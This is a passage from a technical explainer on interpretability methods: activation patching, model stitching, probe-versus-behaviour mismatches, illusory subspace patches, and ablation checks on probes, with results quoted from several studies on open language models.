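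A second open model, OLMo 2, showed the same pattern at this layer, but the two models differed below the middle of the network. In Apertus, the hidden states at the text's tokens transferred roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference at several lower layers, while in OLMo 2 they transferred none of it at any layer. Fine-tuning had somewhat changed how Apertus represented the texts, although probes at those tokens barely detected the change.

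Patching every token at one layer is equivalent to model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. When Laubrock joined the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus to the last 24 layers of the base model, d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.50. The changed weights in the early layers were therefore enough to spoil the judgement, even though by layer 16 the difference was in the states after the text.

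### The same probe score with two different changes

Laubrock also tested negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe at the last token separated true from false statements perfectly, yet both models answered "False" almost every time. The d′ of their answers was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54, the highest measurable value, for Apertus, while the probes still separated the statements perfectly.

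In both base models, a probe trained on plain statements ranked true and false negated statements the wrong way round, with separations of −1.28 and −1.43. It had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, and ignored the "not". After fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way on the new activations ranked the negated statements correctly, with separations of +0.69 and +3.05.

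Patching showed that fine-tuning had changed the two models differently. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned hidden states at the statement's tokens into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, but none at layer 20 or later. The base model's upper layers could already use a well-represented negation, and fine-tuning supplied one. In Apertus, the states at the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, while the states at the tokens after it transferred 96% at layer 10. Probes at the last token did not reveal either change because their scores were perfect both before and after fine-tuning.

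Laubrock points out that the tokens after a statement already contain information from it by layer 16, because of computation in earlier layers. Patching them at that layer therefore shows where the difference is at that point, but not which computation produced it.

### Finding the components that rebuild a property

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the difference between the class means of a later probe's score can be split into each component's contribution. These contributions can show how a property comes back after an ablation.

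Suppose a probe at layer 20 has class means 5 points apart. Attention head A contributes 4 of these points, head B contributes nothing, and everything else contributes 1. After the researcher ablates head A, the means are still 3.8 points apart. Head B now contributes 2.8 of these points, which are new, and the remaining 1 comes from a copy of the signal that existed before the ablation.

To confirm that head B is responsible, the researcher keeps head A ablated and replaces head B's output on each input with its output from the unablated run. If the distance falls to 1 point, the rebuilt signal came from head B. If the model's behaviour also fails only at this step, the rebuilt signal had preserved it. A null result from ablating head A alone would then have been misleading, because the model depended on the signal but had a second way to produce it.

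### When the probe and the behaviour disagree

A probe's accuracy can stay almost constant while the model's own accuracy on the same task changes greatly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a language model read nine sentences while the researchers added a vector to the activations of one of them. The model then had to name the altered sentence. At an early checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B, a probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, further training had raised the probe's accuracy to 99.1% and the model's to 89.6%.

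The probe also reached 37.2% on the network's random starting weights, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels, so some of its accuracy was a by-product of the architecture. The behavioural score depends on the set-up, so a low score on one version of a task doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

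The mismatch also occurs in image networks. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four image networks into 16 equal groups, according to how active they were and how much more they responded to one class of image than to others. Probes were also accurate on groups that responded much less to the target class than to the rest, but deleting those groups had no effect on recognising the class. Deleting units that were both very active and strongly tuned to the class did the most damage.

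Activity may matter here partly because Hayne and colleagues deleted units by setting them to zero, which is a much bigger change for a unit that is usually very active.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They replaced a model's MLPs with an approximation built from many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. They then ablated the features that contributed to only one of the two. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

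| Concept | Probe score before | After removing probe-only features | Next token changed | After removing output-only features | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

For toxicity and sentiment, the probe's score dropped sharply while every next token stayed the same. The score and the next tokens separated less cleanly for truthfulness, where removing the features common to both lists lowered the score to 2.9 and changed 67% of the tokens.

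These results show that a frozen probe's score and the next token can change independently. They are weaker evidence that the models don't use the concepts. The next word after a toxic sentence may have little to do with its toxicity, so a fair test would have the model produce something that depends on toxicity, such as a content rating. Palit and colleagues also chose the features for their influence on the same quantities they then measured, and the output-only sets were 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only ones. They didn't refit the probes, so a new probe might still have been able to read the concepts.

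In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features moved the sentiment score from −0.47 to +2.40. The new score is about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe its magnitude as smaller. The score also changed sign, which would reverse the label given by a frozen probe with a threshold at 0.

### Patches that work through an inactive pathway

Researchers often test whether a model uses a direction by patching only that direction instead of the whole state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't use the direction on ordinary inputs.

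The paper's example is a small network with three hidden units. For an input x, let the units and the output be

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals x and comes entirely through h₃. The first unit holds x but is not connected to the output. The second is connected but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, using another input x′ as the source. The component along v differs between the two runs by (x′ − x)/√2, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂. The output becomes

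2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

Patching h₃, the unit the network actually uses, gives the same result. Patching along v moves information from a unit that has no effect on the output into a unit that is normally inactive. Copying both h₁ and h₂ in full from the other run would leave the output at x.

Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the component along v changes the units to (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. This could wrongly suggest that the network had depended on v. A probe trained on rescaled activations can end up with a direction like v, because converting its weights back to raw activations inflates those on units that barely vary.

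The paper recommends two checks. The first is to remove the part of v that has no connection to the output and patch along what remains. In the example, only h₂ remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so the patch has no effect, which exposes the illusion. The second is to compare how much ordinary inputs vary along the two parts of v. In the example, they vary along h₁ but not h₂.

Researchers disagree about how often this explains results in real language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that Wu and colleagues reject the dormant-pathway interpretation of one published case. Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general explanation, based on how researchers choose the direction. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect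 than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

This rule holds exactly for the small network because the network is linear. Patching along v changes the output by x′ − x. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two changes cancel.

Patching along a direction often has too large an effect when training chooses the direction. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a direction such that patching along it produces a desired answer. On a film-review task with a small Qwen model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that replacing the entire last state moved the answer exactly as much as replacing the whole input, while patching along one learned direction moved it three times as far. The usual training loss rewards ever larger effects. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing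 the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

They suggest patching the whole state at the same site as a reference, since this involves no training. If patching a single direction has a bigger effect than patching the whole state, the extra effect is no evidence that the model uses that direction. Passing this check doesn't prove that the model uses the direction either, since in the small network patching v has the same effect as patching all three units. The right reference in that case is patching h₁ and h₂ together.

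### Completeness and selectivity

An ablation is a good test of whether a model uses a property only if it removes that property and nothing else. Completeness measures how much of the property it removed, and selectivity how much of everything else it left alone. (This is a different quantity from the selectivity of a control task, which compares two accuracies of one probe.) A simple version of both uses refitted probes:

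completeness = 1 − (target accuracy after − chance) / (target accuracy before − chance)

selectivity = (control accuracy after − chance) / (control accuracy before − chance)

The control is a property that the ablation should not affect. If the ablation lowers the target probe's accuracy from 90% to 60% and the control probe's from 90% to 86%, and chance is 50%, then completeness is 0.75 and selectivity is 0.90.

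Behaviour is hard to interpret without these two numbers. In Jiang's transformer trained on bracket depth, ablating the probe's direction removed close to a third of the model's task accuracy, but a refitted probe still reached 100% accuracy, so completeness was 0 by this measure. The model was sensitive to that direction, but the drop in task accuracy doesn't show how it would perform without information about depth.

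| Completeness | Selectivity | Behaviour | What follows about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Unchanged | Nothing, since the property is still there |
| Low | Any | Worse | The model is sensitive to the edit, but perhaps not to losing the property |
| High | Low | Worse | The damage may come from other lost information |
| High | High | Worse | Evidence that the model uses the property at this site |
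| High | High | Unchanged | The model doesn't need the property at this site in the form that the probes can read |

Both scores hold only for the kind of probe and the control properties that the researcher chose.

### Ablation as a check on safety probes

Someone using a probe to detect harmful behaviour may want evidence that its direction also controls that behaviour. Steering tests only whether a push along the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour. This is weak evidence, because a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can also change what a model does. A stricter proposal is to ablate the direction as well, which tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and to conclude that it controls the behaviour only if the behaviour changes.

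The proposal is sensible as a routine check, because it would catch a direction that predicts a behaviour very well but has no influence on it. But neither outcome is as conclusive as the word "necessity" suggests. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may be using a second copy of the same information, or a later component may have rebuilt it. If the behaviour does change, the ablation may have activated a normally inactive pathway, or disturbed everything downstream by removing a large average component.

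A probe that fails the check can still be useful as a detector, because its direction can track the behaviour without causing it. But the failure rules out using that direction to suppress the behaviour, at least at that layer.

The usual controls for ablations apply here too: mean ablation, random directions of similar variance and a refitted probe. If the researcher tried several layers and training methods until one ablation worked, the final choice also needs a test on new prompts. Any rule for predicting from the probe alone whether ablation will work needs a test on other models and other behaviours, because a cutoff chosen to separate the successes from the failures in a few models will fit those models well.

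### Which results justify which claim

A researcher can show that a probe no longer works using only the frozen probe and labelled data. To show that the model's representation of the property has changed, the researcher also needs to refit probes. A claim about how the model uses the property requires a causal test as well.

| Results | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| The frozen probe fails, and a new threshold restores it | This probe no longer works at its old threshold |
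| The frozen probe fails, a refitted one works, and nobody has compared directions or behaviour | This probe no longer works |
| Old and new probes work at home but fail on each other's activations, by more than two probes from one network would | The property's direction has changed, with no conclusion about use |
| Refits fail at one layer and token, and nobody has tested others | The property is no longer linearly readable there |
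| Refits fail at one layer and work at later ones, where certain components contribute more than before | The network rebuilds the property downstream |
| Probes are unchanged, behaviour differs, and patching some tokens transfers the difference | The model uses its activations differently, and the patch shows where the difference lies |
| Refits fail at all tokens from one layer onward, control probes still work, the task suffers, and restoring the original states repairs it | The model has lost usable information about the property |
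| Refits fail, but the model still does the task | The model uses another form or another route, or doesn't need the property from that layer onward |

The last row describes the one Mamba run on parity in which a new linear probe scored at chance but the network still solved the task. Patching in the whole state from a run on a different input can help in such cases, because it makes no assumption about how the network encodes the property. In a larger Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, Jiang patched the whole state near the top of the network and recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two runs' outputs. The state evidently contained the information that determined the output, although ablating any single probe direction in that model had no clearly larger effect than ablating a random one.
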